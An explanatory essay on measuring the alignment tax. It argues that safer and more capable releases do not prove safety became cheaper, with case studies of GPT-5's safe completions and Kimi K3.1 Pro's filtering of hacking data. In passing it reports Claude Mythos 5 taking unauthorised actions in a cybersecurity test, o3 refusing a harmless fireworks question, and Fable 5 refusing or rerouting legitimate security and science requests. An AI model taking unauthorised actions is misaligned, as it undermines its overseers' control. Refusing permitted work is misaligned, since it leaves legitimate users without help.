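# Mistaking capability gains for a falling alignment tax

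## What the alignment tax is and where it arises in training

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up by making an AI model safe, compared with the same model without the safety work. The loss can be lower scores on capability tests, extra money and labour, or delay. Most discussion of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid harmful behaviour of their own.

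Companies tend to present each new generation of models as both safer and more capable than the last, and some readers conclude that the alignment tax has fallen between generations. Has it, and what would we need to measure to find out?

### How developers make a model

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any given text. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the released product. Most of the training happens in the second and third stages.

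In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts the text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably try to help. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions of the same kind.

Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction training, the developer shows the model example conversations to imitate, or has people compare its answers and rewards the kind they prefer. In reasoning training, the developer sets problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewards correct results. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps before they answer. Safety training uses much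 the same methods to teach the model, for example, to decline to help with a weapon or not to deceive the person using it.

In practice, developers mix safety data with other training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses a published recipe whose first post-training step contains 2.15 million conversations on science, general chat, instruction following and safety. About 150,000 of them, or 7%, are safety examples. The second step uses 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 26,000 of which concern safety. In such a run, the developer never has a finished, useful model that has not yet had safety training.

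Developers also add safety measures before and after post-training, by filtering harmful material out of the pretraining text and by putting filters around the finished model that block some requests and answers. Post-training is still the usual place for teaching safe behaviour, and it has also become a main source of new ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Developers might therefore lose capability to safety in the same stage where they are quickly adding it.

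### The tax as a difference between two scores

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. By late 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, and above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores can be misleading because many common benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and in some cases developers have trained models on the test questions.

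Write Y for the observed score, the one that the released, safety-trained model gets. Write U for the score that the model would have got had the developer left out safety training and kept everything else. The alignment tax is then

T = U − Y.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. The released model answers 385 correctly, so Y is 77%. A twin with the same base model and the same instruction and reasoning training, but no safety training, answers 400 correctly, so U is 80%. The tax, T, is 3 percentage points. If the twin had answered only 380 correctly, T would be −1, and safety training would have improved the score.

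Anyone with access to the released model can measure Y. U is harder to measure because the developer may never have built the model it belongs to, so researchers use several different models as stand-ins. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax in nearly the same way, as the score before the safety stages minus the score after them, but its formula starts from the pretrained model.

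It is not obvious that training a model to refuse bomb-making instructions should make it any worse at programming. The explanation that Sun and colleagues pursue is interference: all of a model's abilities share one set of weights, so a change made for the sake of one ability can disturb another. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the procedure computes a gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the model's error fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Let g_safe be the gradient of the error on safety examples, and g the gradient of the error on some programming examples. A safety step changes the weights by −η g_safe, where η is a small step size. For small steps, the programming error then changes by approximately

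−η ⟨g, g_safe⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly similar directions, and a step that reduces the safety error also reduces the programming error. If it is negative, they point in broadly opposite directions, and each step towards safety makes the model slightly worse at programming. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles, and the safety step has almost no effect on programming.

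To reduce this interference, Sun and colleagues estimate the gradients for a few general abilities from small samples of data, then remove the part of each safety training step that lies along those gradients. On two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (weights), the method gave a better combination of safety and general ability than ordinary safety training did. This supports interference as one cause of the tax. Sun and colleagues name the choice of data, badly specified objectives and the sensitivity of benchmarks among other possible causes.

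They also name the calibration of refusals, which lowers a score in a different way. A model may be able to answer a harmless chemistry question but refuse because it resembles a dangerous one. The benchmark counts the refusal as a wrong answer, so T is the same as if the model had lost the ability.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, uses "alignment tax" for a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and evaluation protocols. It treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, not to assume that usefulness must fall.

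### Where the term came from and why the size of the tax matters

The usual reference for the term is *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), a conference talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The talk separates two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading developers to bear the extra cost or helping them coordinate so that all of them do. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or finding cheaper ways to align existing kinds. The underlying worry is older than the talk. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how much development time alignment would add.

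Christiano's distinction affects what a new release can show. A company that releases a safer model may have found a method with a lower alignment tax, or it may have accepted a higher one.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They used a very simple alignment method, a long prompt placed before each task and made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They ran the same models with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt hurt the small models but helped the two largest, so T was negative for those two models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered performance slightly, and the loss did not depend much on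 model size.

In the same paper, reformatting the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did, so the effect of an arbitrary choice in the test can easily exceed a small measured tax. A prompt is also a light intervention, and Askell and colleagues pointed out that their result did not mean heavier ones would have no alignment tax.

The size of the tax affects whether developers will accept it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases presumably fall in between, where competition matters. Jan Leike, then the head of alignment research at OpenAI, considered several companies with equally capable base models in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If one company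 makes its model safer but somewhat worse at programming, customers who care about programming have a reason to move to a less careful competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since customers who use a model through an API can switch very easily.

Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safety measures. These made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted. The example is weak evidence, as Leike acknowledged, because the products differed in several other ways. The incentive also exists without competitors, since a less capable model is worth less to its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related pressure on developers to put speed ahead of risk management when the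 field moves fast.

Leike distinguished three kinds of alignment tax. One is the performance tax, a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. OpenAI saw this loss when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training.

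A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing and payment for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a more expensive model, even if the alignment work got no cheaper. In practice, though, Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models.

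The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of Leike's essay it took about three, because the company could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to last, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques. Safety problems can also delay a developer before it has a finished model to align. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks the month before.

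These taxes can move in different directions. If the delay falls from nine months to three, the finished model may have lost either more or fewer points on a mathematics test than its predecessor did. People who believe the alignment tax is falling usually point to what new models can do, so from here on "tax" alone means the performance tax, T. Its natural unit is benchmark points, though Leike also suggested converting it into the extra computing needed to make up the loss.

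### Removing one ingredient

Researchers use an ablation to find out what one part of a training procedure contributes. They train the model again without that part, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. For the alignment tax, that part is safety training, and the difference in capability scores is T.

Askell and colleagues had an easy case, because anyone can delete a prompt and rerun the test. Testing an ingredient of training requires a second training run. Tice and colleagues did this for a safety measure that is unusual in being applied during pretraining. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each taking about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from the same text plus about 1% of synthetic documents describing AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations.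 The models then had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in scenarios the documents had not covered. The first version chose the unsafe action 40% of the time, and the second 6%. Across seven capability benchmarks, the safety measures lowered the average score by at most 4 points. Because the versions were otherwise so similar, it is reasonable to attribute both differences to the change in the text, apart from chance variation between training runs.

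Keeping "everything else the same" still requires a choice about whether to replace the data that is removed. For a third version, Tice and colleagues removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and drew again from the remaining documents so that this model trained on as much text as the first. Otherwise they would have measured the effect of less training together with the effect of different text. A developer who removes the safety examples from post-training can likewise accept a shorter run or add more programming examples in their place. Adding programming examples will probably raise U on a programming benchmark, and the measured tax with it, because the tax then includes the benefit of the practice that safety training displaced.

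## Why a safer and more useful model does not show that safety got cheaper

Companies usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which differs from it in almost every way, and seldom publish an ablation. In a typical case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is substantially stronger across the board than Claude Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades. It also reports that Opus 5 is Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to draw the tested model into misbehaving and another grades the result. Similarly, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reports that GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than the earlier o3.

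In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that, by several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Jan Leike, by then the head of alignment at Anthropic, described rapid progress in *Alignment is not solved*. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. One exception is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic found to be about as aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than its own preview version.

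Barak thought alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and did not conclude that the alignment tax had fallen. Others have drawn that conclusion. Zehen Labs' *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature*, for instance, compares small models from two generations of the open Qwen family and concludes that better data erased the tax.

### The missing premise

The inference runs as follows:

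1. The new model scores higher on capability tests than its predecessor.
2. The new model also scores higher on safety tests.
3. Therefore, making a model safe now costs less capability than it did before.

Even if both premises are true, they don't show that the alignment tax, T, fell. They concern only Y, the score with safety training, and a safety score, whereas T also depends on U, the score without safety training.

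Since T = U − Y, the observed score is Y = U − T. Write Δ for the change from one generation to the next. Then

ΔY = ΔU − ΔT, and so ΔT = ΔU − ΔY.

The tax fell only if U rose less than Y did. The conclusion requires this as a third premise, but released scores give no information about how much U changed.

Between generations, U changes, usually by a lot, so a safer model with a higher capability score may not have a lower tax. The inference is tempting because it works when U is fixed. Suppose a developer tries two safety recipes on the same base model, keeping the instruction and reasoning training fixed. If one recipe gives both a safer model and a higher capability score, it has a lower tax, because ΔU is zero and every point gained in Y is a point taken off T.

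### Three histories behind one score

Suppose a first-generation model would have scored 60 out of 100 without safety training but scores 56 with it, an alignment tax of 4 points. The second-generation model scores 76 after safety training and is also safer. These results don't show whether the tax fell, because we don't know what the second model would have scored without safety training.

| Score without safety training (U) | Tax (T) | Observed score (Y) | Change in the tax since generation 1 |
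|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 2 | 76 | Halved |
| 80 | 4 | 76 | None |
| 86 | 10 | 76 | More than doubled |

All three histories fit the released scores exactly. If the tax is now 10, the developer gives up more than twice as many points as before, but its customers get a model that is 20 points better. We can't tell which history is true from the higher safety score either, because the developer may have found a method that sacrifices fewer points or may have given up more points.

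Jumps of this size occur. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Mercor had never recorded a larger jump on that benchmark between consecutive frontier releases.

The example also makes the inference easier by giving the first generation's tax. Outsiders seldom know that number either. When they don't, each generation adds one equation and two unknowns, so they can learn no more about the tax from a long run of released scores than from a single pair.

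The argument shows that the inference is invalid, meaning that its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. It doesn't show that the tax is growing, and the tax may in fact have fallen. The score of 76 is not evidence for either change, and a fall in Y would not prove that the tax rose, since U might have fallen instead.

### What the released scores do establish

The scores do put a limit on the tax. No model can score above 100, so U is at most 100, and

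T ≤ 100 − Y.

In the example, the tax is at most 44 points for the first generation and at most 24 for the second. The limit fell by 20 points only because Y rose by 20 points. A tax that grows from 4 to 10 points is well within both limits.

Sometimes the limit is low enough to show that the tax has fallen. If the first generation's tax is known to be 4 points and the second generation scores 97, the second generation's tax can't exceed 3 points on that benchmark. However, a test this easy for the model leaves little room to measure a loss. If the model would have scored 99 without safety training, the tax is 2 points, but the same training might lower its score by much more on a harder test.

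For current models on difficult benchmarks, the limit is too loose to be very useful. Fable 5's score of 65.5% on Mercor's benchmark allows a tax of up to 34.5 points, more than its whole improvement over Opus 4.8. The score sets no useful lower limit, because T can be negative.

### What else changes between generations

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two or more causes change at the same time, and the data cannot separate their effects. Here the reader wants the effect of a change in the safety recipe, but the developer has changed the rest of the model as well:

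- **Data.** A newer model has usually learned from more recent text and often from better-selected text. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material, so outsiders can't work out how it differs from the previous model's.
- **Size.** A model with more parameters can generally store more knowledge and solve harder problems.
- **Architecture.** Developers alter the way a model's computations fit together, which can improve its performance for the same amount of training.
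- **Reasoning training.** Leike noted that pretraining kept improving in the years to 2026 while reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind reasoning training, became "a much bigger deal".
- **Inference compute.** This is the computing a model uses to answer a question. A model that can write out more intermediate steps tends to score higher with no change to its weights.

Inference compute can differ within a single table of results, which makes it easy to overlook. Mercor, for example, listed Opus 4.8 at a setting called High, Opus 4.7 at Max and GPT 5.5 at xHigh. Prices can also differ. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so buyers are paying more money for some of the extra points it scores.

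All of these changes can raise U. In the history where the tax grows from 4 to 10, suppose a better base model adds 16 points to U and more reasoning training adds 10, so U rises from 60 to 86. The 6-point increase in the tax offsets part of that 26-point gain, so the released score rises by 20, the only change the announcement reports.

Testing the two models on more benchmarks does not remove the confounding, because they have different base models and reasoning training no matter how many benchmarks are used. More benchmarks only reduce the chance that one odd test misleads the reader.

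### A parallel from car regulation

Economists have faced a similar problem with cars. To judge how strict fuel economy standards can be, American regulators need to know how fast the technology is improving. The fuel economy of new vehicles is a poor measure of this, because manufacturers can use a better engine to move a heavier car faster instead of saving fuel.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, separated the two with data on nearly all the vehicles sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. Fuel economy rose by 15% over the period. Knittel estimated that it could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and engine power had stayed at their 1980 levels. For passenger cars, one of the fitted equations was, in simplified form,

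ln(miles per gallon) = A − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) + smaller terms,

where ln is the natural logarithm and A is a number that rises from year to year as the technology improves. The two coefficients are the price of weight and power in fuel economy. A car with 10% less weight goes about 4% further on a gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower about 2.6% further.

The average car on offer had 111 horsepower in 1980 and 247 in 2006. By this equation, the extra power alone made the 2006 cars' fuel economy about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Drivers were giving up more fuel economy for power than before, but better technology more than made up for the loss, and average fuel economy rose from 22.9 to 27.1 miles per gallon. Someone who knew only that cars had become more powerful and more economical might have wrongly concluded that power no longer reduced fuel economy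 much. A safety tax could likewise grow unnoticed while benchmark scores rise.

The parallel with cars does not extend to measurement. Knittel had about 14,000 observations of passenger cars, with published figures for weight and power. In any one year, hundreds of cars on sale used similar technology but differed in weight and power, so Knittel could estimate how much extra fuel added weight and added power each required. An AI company releases a few models a year, usually with one set of safety methods each, and there is no agreed measure of a model's safety comparable to horsepower.

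Knittel remarked that nobody ever sees a 2006 Honda Accord built with 1980 technology. As a substitute for such cars, one of Knittel's checks on the results matched each 2006 vehicle with the four most similar ones from 1980. AI developers have an advantage here, because they could train the model they need for comparison by leaving the safety data out of a second run.

### If buyers only see the finished product

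One response is that the tax doesn't matter, because customers can't buy U. They choose among the models on sale, and if this year's model scores 76 where last year's scored 56, they are better off regardless of what the developer gave up.

This is right as advice to a customer, but it overlooks the developer's choice between releasing the new model with its safety training and releasing it with less. Last year's model is irrelevant to that choice. If the tax is 2, a developer that skips safety training can offer 78 instead of 76, and few customers would notice. If the tax is 10, it can offer 86, a gain equal to half a generation's progress in the example. The temptation to skip safety training therefore depends on T, and a rise in Y does not reduce it. Tice and colleagues likewise expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when the techniques are simple to implement and do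 little damage to general capabilities.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards. It passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work could also go to the weaker model. A security researcher whose work is redirected this way loses the difference between what Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can do on that work, even though Fable 5 beats last year's models at other tasks.

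A more ambitious version of the objection is that the market will reward safety without intervention. The company AE Studio argued in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* that aligned models will become the competitive choice once their reliability has commercial value. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it for alignment, and leading companies now use it largely because it makes models better at their tasks.

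The example isn't evidence about T as defined here. Where this training makes a model more useful, it counts as usefulness training, and a twin without safety training would get it too, so it raises U and Y together. AE Studio may still be right that some safety training improves the product, but that would be a claim that T is negative, and testing it would require comparing the model with its twin.

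In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) also credits competition, arguing that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Misalignment scores did fall sharply in 2025 while capabilities rose, though Rinehart warns that the trend may not last. Even if competition caused the drop, it could have done so by making companies spend more on safety, in which case the models became safer at a higher cost.

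### Would anyone notice a large tax?

It may seem unlikely that a company could lose 10 points on an important benchmark without anyone finding out. Developers watch their scores closely, and thousands of outsiders test every major release.

Some of the ways that safety measures make a model less useful are noticed quickly, because a tester can see a refusal and can often tell that the request was harmless. Independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the rate of these fallbacks reached 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

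A loss of ability is harder to see. If safety training has made a model slightly worse at mathematics, the resulting wrong answers look the same as wrong answers to problems that were always too hard for it. Outsiders could recognise the loss only by comparing the model with a twin that had no safety training, which they don't have. They see that the score rose from 56 for the previous model to 76, and they have no reason to suspect that it could have been 86.

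A small tax can also fall within a benchmark's margin of error. Mercor gives its score for Fable 5 as 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. A tax of 4 points is smaller than that margin, and so is an increase in the tax from 4 points to 10.

A developer may know whether its model's alignment tax is large or negligible when the public does not. Anthropic, for example, has a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 without safeguards, which it used to test whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. But unless otherwise noted, the evaluations in the system card are of the final model with safeguards included.

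A footnote by one insider, Leike, suggests that the tax is small. He wrote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart. This is some evidence that good behaviour and ability are fairly separate in current models, but it is not a measurement. "Just as smart" presumably means as smart as the Claude that Anthropic released. If someone made the evil version by retraining that model, it would start with whatever losses the safety training had caused. Its score would match Y, and U would still be unknown.

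### Is a falling tax the simplest explanation?

The remaining objection is that a falling tax is the most natural explanation, even though others are possible. Engineers usually get better at things with practice. AE Studio compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also gives technical reasons to expect improvement. It argues that aligned behaviour is just another capability, and that larger models learn new behaviour from less data and forget little of what they already know, so safety training should disrupt them less.

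An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. AI agents searched for ways to correct failures such as deception, and their methods improved safety scores while preserving capability. The best method for deception stayed effective on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic has also updated the biology safeguards on Fable 5, a model already in use. According to an announcement listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the update substantially cut false positives, the harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake. The underlying model stayed the same, so U did too. As long as the updated filter still catches the dangerous requests, this is a real fall in the alignment tax, although it concerns a filter and not safety training.

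These are good reasons to take a falling tax seriously, but they come from the study of safety methods, and a new release's higher score adds almost nothing to them. In the example, the first generation's tax was 4 points, so eliminating it would have raised the score only from 56 to 60. The other 16 points of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, unless safety training had begun to raise scores substantially. Any plausible account of the new model therefore includes a large increase in U, and an increase of about 20 points would explain the whole improvement without any change in the tax. The simplest explanation is that the tax stayed at 4 points and the underlying model improved.

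A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that before the release a reader considers the three histories equally likely, with taxes of 2, 4 and 10. The reader also expects U to be about 80, with a standard deviation of 10 points, whatever the tax turns out to be. The new model then scores 76, so U must be 78, 80 or 86. If the reader's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution, the relative likelihoods of those values are

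exp(−0.02) : exp(0) : exp(−0.18) ≈ 0.98 : 1 : 0.84.

The three histories started at 33% each, and after the release their probabilities are about 35%, 36% and 30%. The reader has learned a lot about how good the new model is but almost nothing about the tax. A more precise forecast of U would make the score more informative, but forecasting U to within a few points would require most of the knowledge that the missing twin would provide.

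For solar power, analysts could also measure the cost directly, using prices per watt for each period, rather than infer it from the growing output of solar farms. The technical arguments for a decline in the alignment tax still need to be checked against the size of the loss in actual models, and not all the evidence supports one. Across 17 models, *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found no significant relation between a model's size and a safety tax measured by refusals.

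## Two releases that allow both comparisons: GPT-5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each published two kinds of comparison alongside a new release. One compares the new model with its predecessor. The other compares two versions of the same model that differ, as far as the developer could manage, only in their safety training or safety data. With both, we can check how much a comparison between releases misleads us about the effect of the safety work.

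### How OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning model o3 to judge from a request whether the user meant harm, and then either to comply fully or to refuse. In its August 2025 paper on GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI illustrated the weakness of this approach with two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 fully answered the neutrally worded question and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Such questions are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

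For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completion, a method that rewards the model for the content of its answer instead of its guess about the user's intent. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer when the question is harmless, a general answer without operational detail when a full one would be risky, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. For each answer the model tries, two other models give scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's content policy, and the helpfulness score, h, measures how much it helps the user. The reward is their product:

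r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a risky chemistry question scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the general explanation. A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is.

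OpenAI also changed its content policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may now give general information it would previously have withheld, but it should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to do harm.

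### The controlled pair and the production pair

To compare safe completion with refusal training, OpenAI trained two versions of a model, one with each method. The training setup was similar to that of o4-mini, another of its reasoning models. This controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining text, amount of safety training and other post-training.

The production pair is o3, which was trained with refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion. The models also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. OpenAI describes the pair as more realistic but less clean as an ablation.

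Human reviewers judged both pairs on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real ChatGPT use. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as safe, then picked the more helpful answer or called a tie.

| Human ratings | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe, refusal training | 87% | 85% |
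| Rated safe, safe completion | 90% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, refusal training | 30% | 32% |
| Judged more helpful, safe completion | 53% | 56% |
| Fall in clearly unsafe answers (rated 0) | 33% | 50% |
| Rise in average safety rating | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The helpfulness results are nearly the same for both pairs. Safe completion led by 23 percentage points in the controlled pair and 24 in the production pair. Excluding ties, it won 64% of the comparisons in both. Comparing only o3 and GPT-5 Thinking would therefore have given about the right impression of how much more helpful the new method made the answers.

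The safety results differ more. Clearly unsafe answers fell by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking but only by a third in the controlled pair, and the average safety rating rose about twice as much between the two production models. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because the gap between the two rises is about 3.5 times its standard error, based on the standard errors OpenAI gives for the average ratings. However, this calculation treats several people's ratings of the same answer as independent.

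The two comparisons disagreed more under automated grading. OpenAI had a reasoning model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts, which also covered hate speech, erotic content and sensitive personal data. On prompts with clearly malicious intent, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 10 percentage points more often than o3 did. In the controlled pair, the two methods were about equally safe on such prompts, and safe completion did slightly worse on those about illicit behaviour. Someone who saw only the production results would have credited the method with a large gain that the controlled experiment did not find.

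The same happened with 620 prompts about biological risks. GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer and more helpful than o3. In the controlled pair, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale but left safety unchanged.

Helpfulness differed little between the pairs, even though GPT-5 Thinking was a more capable model than o3. This is probably because all the prompts were safety-related, so a model's score depended more on how much it would tell the user than on its knowledge. The improvement in the underlying model would matter far more on a mathematics or programming test. The agreement on helpfulness is therefore no reason to trust comparisons between releases when the scores measure capability.

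If safe completion worked equally well on both models, subtracting one result from the other would show that it caused 33 points of the 50% fall in clearly unsafe answers and that GPT-5's other improvements caused 17. But OpenAI thinks the method is especially well suited to stronger models such as GPT-5, so it may have caused more of the fall. Checking this would require a version of GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training, and OpenAI reported no such model. Its shorter public summary mentions the controlled experiments, but both of the results charts show o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

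### Why neither pair measures the tax

All four models had safety training, so none of their scores is U, the score without it. But U is the same for both models in the controlled pair, so any difference between their scores is a difference between their taxes. If we count lost helpfulness on safety-related prompts as part of the tax, the experiment is evidence that safe completion has a lower tax than refusal training, though it doesn't show how large either tax is. OpenAI reported no scores for the controlled pair on ordinary capability tests, so we don't know whether the two methods differ in how much they reduce mathematical or programming ability.

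The policy change makes the result harder to interpret. A model that is allowed to give a general overview of a sensitive subject will usually seem more helpful than one that must refuse, whatever reward it was trained with. OpenAI presents the new policy as part of its method and did not test the policy and the reward separately, so some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the looser policy. The human ratings are somewhat reassuring because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy and, by their own standards, rated the safe-completion answers slightly safer.

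The automated helpfulness scores also average only the safe answers, so they can miss a loss of helpfulness. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld technical details that o3 had supplied and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, which is less useful to someone organising a legal display. If the grader marked o3's full answer as unsafe, that answer was excluded from o3's average, and the comparison didn't count the legitimate user's loss. The human reviewers' helpfulness ratings are better evidence because the reviewers compared the two answers whether or not they were safe.

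### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's case concerns a single dangerous ability, and the two comparisons differ in more than the size of the effect they show. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026 and published its weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Anyone can now download and run the model. A developer can't recall an open model or update its safeguards once people have copies, which makes the choice of training data more important.

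According to Maier (2026), Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the ability to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related material in mid-training, a stage of general training between pretraining and post-training. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then used an in-house test to measure how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in a controlled environment.

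Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the three scores that matter:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The score rose by about 48 points between releases, even though the filtering lowered it by 9.5. If K3 had no comparable filtering, the underlying ability rose by about 57 points, and the filtering removed a sixth of that increase. Anyone who compared only the two released models would see a large jump in hacking ability and no sign that Moonshot had tried to limit it.

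With GPT-5, the comparison between releases mostly exaggerated the effect of the safety work. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, it shows the effect in the wrong direction, because the score rose even though the safety measure pushed it down. This is a real example of the masking described in the previous section, and this time the missing score is available.

K3's low starting point doesn't seem to be specific to Moonshot's test. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2% on a different test, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

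The filter was modest, and K3.1 Pro remains much better at exploiting flaws than K3. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it.

### Where the 57 points came from

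K3.1 Pro's increase in ability came mostly from post-training, not from a new base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more compute. Maier also concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. This fits Moonshot's observation that hacking ability rose as post-training grew.

However, Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each piece of a text to the others, with a design in K3.1 Pro that needs less computation to process long texts, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Since Moonshot also filtered data from mid-training, K3.1 Pro probably went through some general training that K3 did not. Neither change looks like the main source of a 57-point rise, but Moonshot has not published enough detail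 to rule out a contribution from either.

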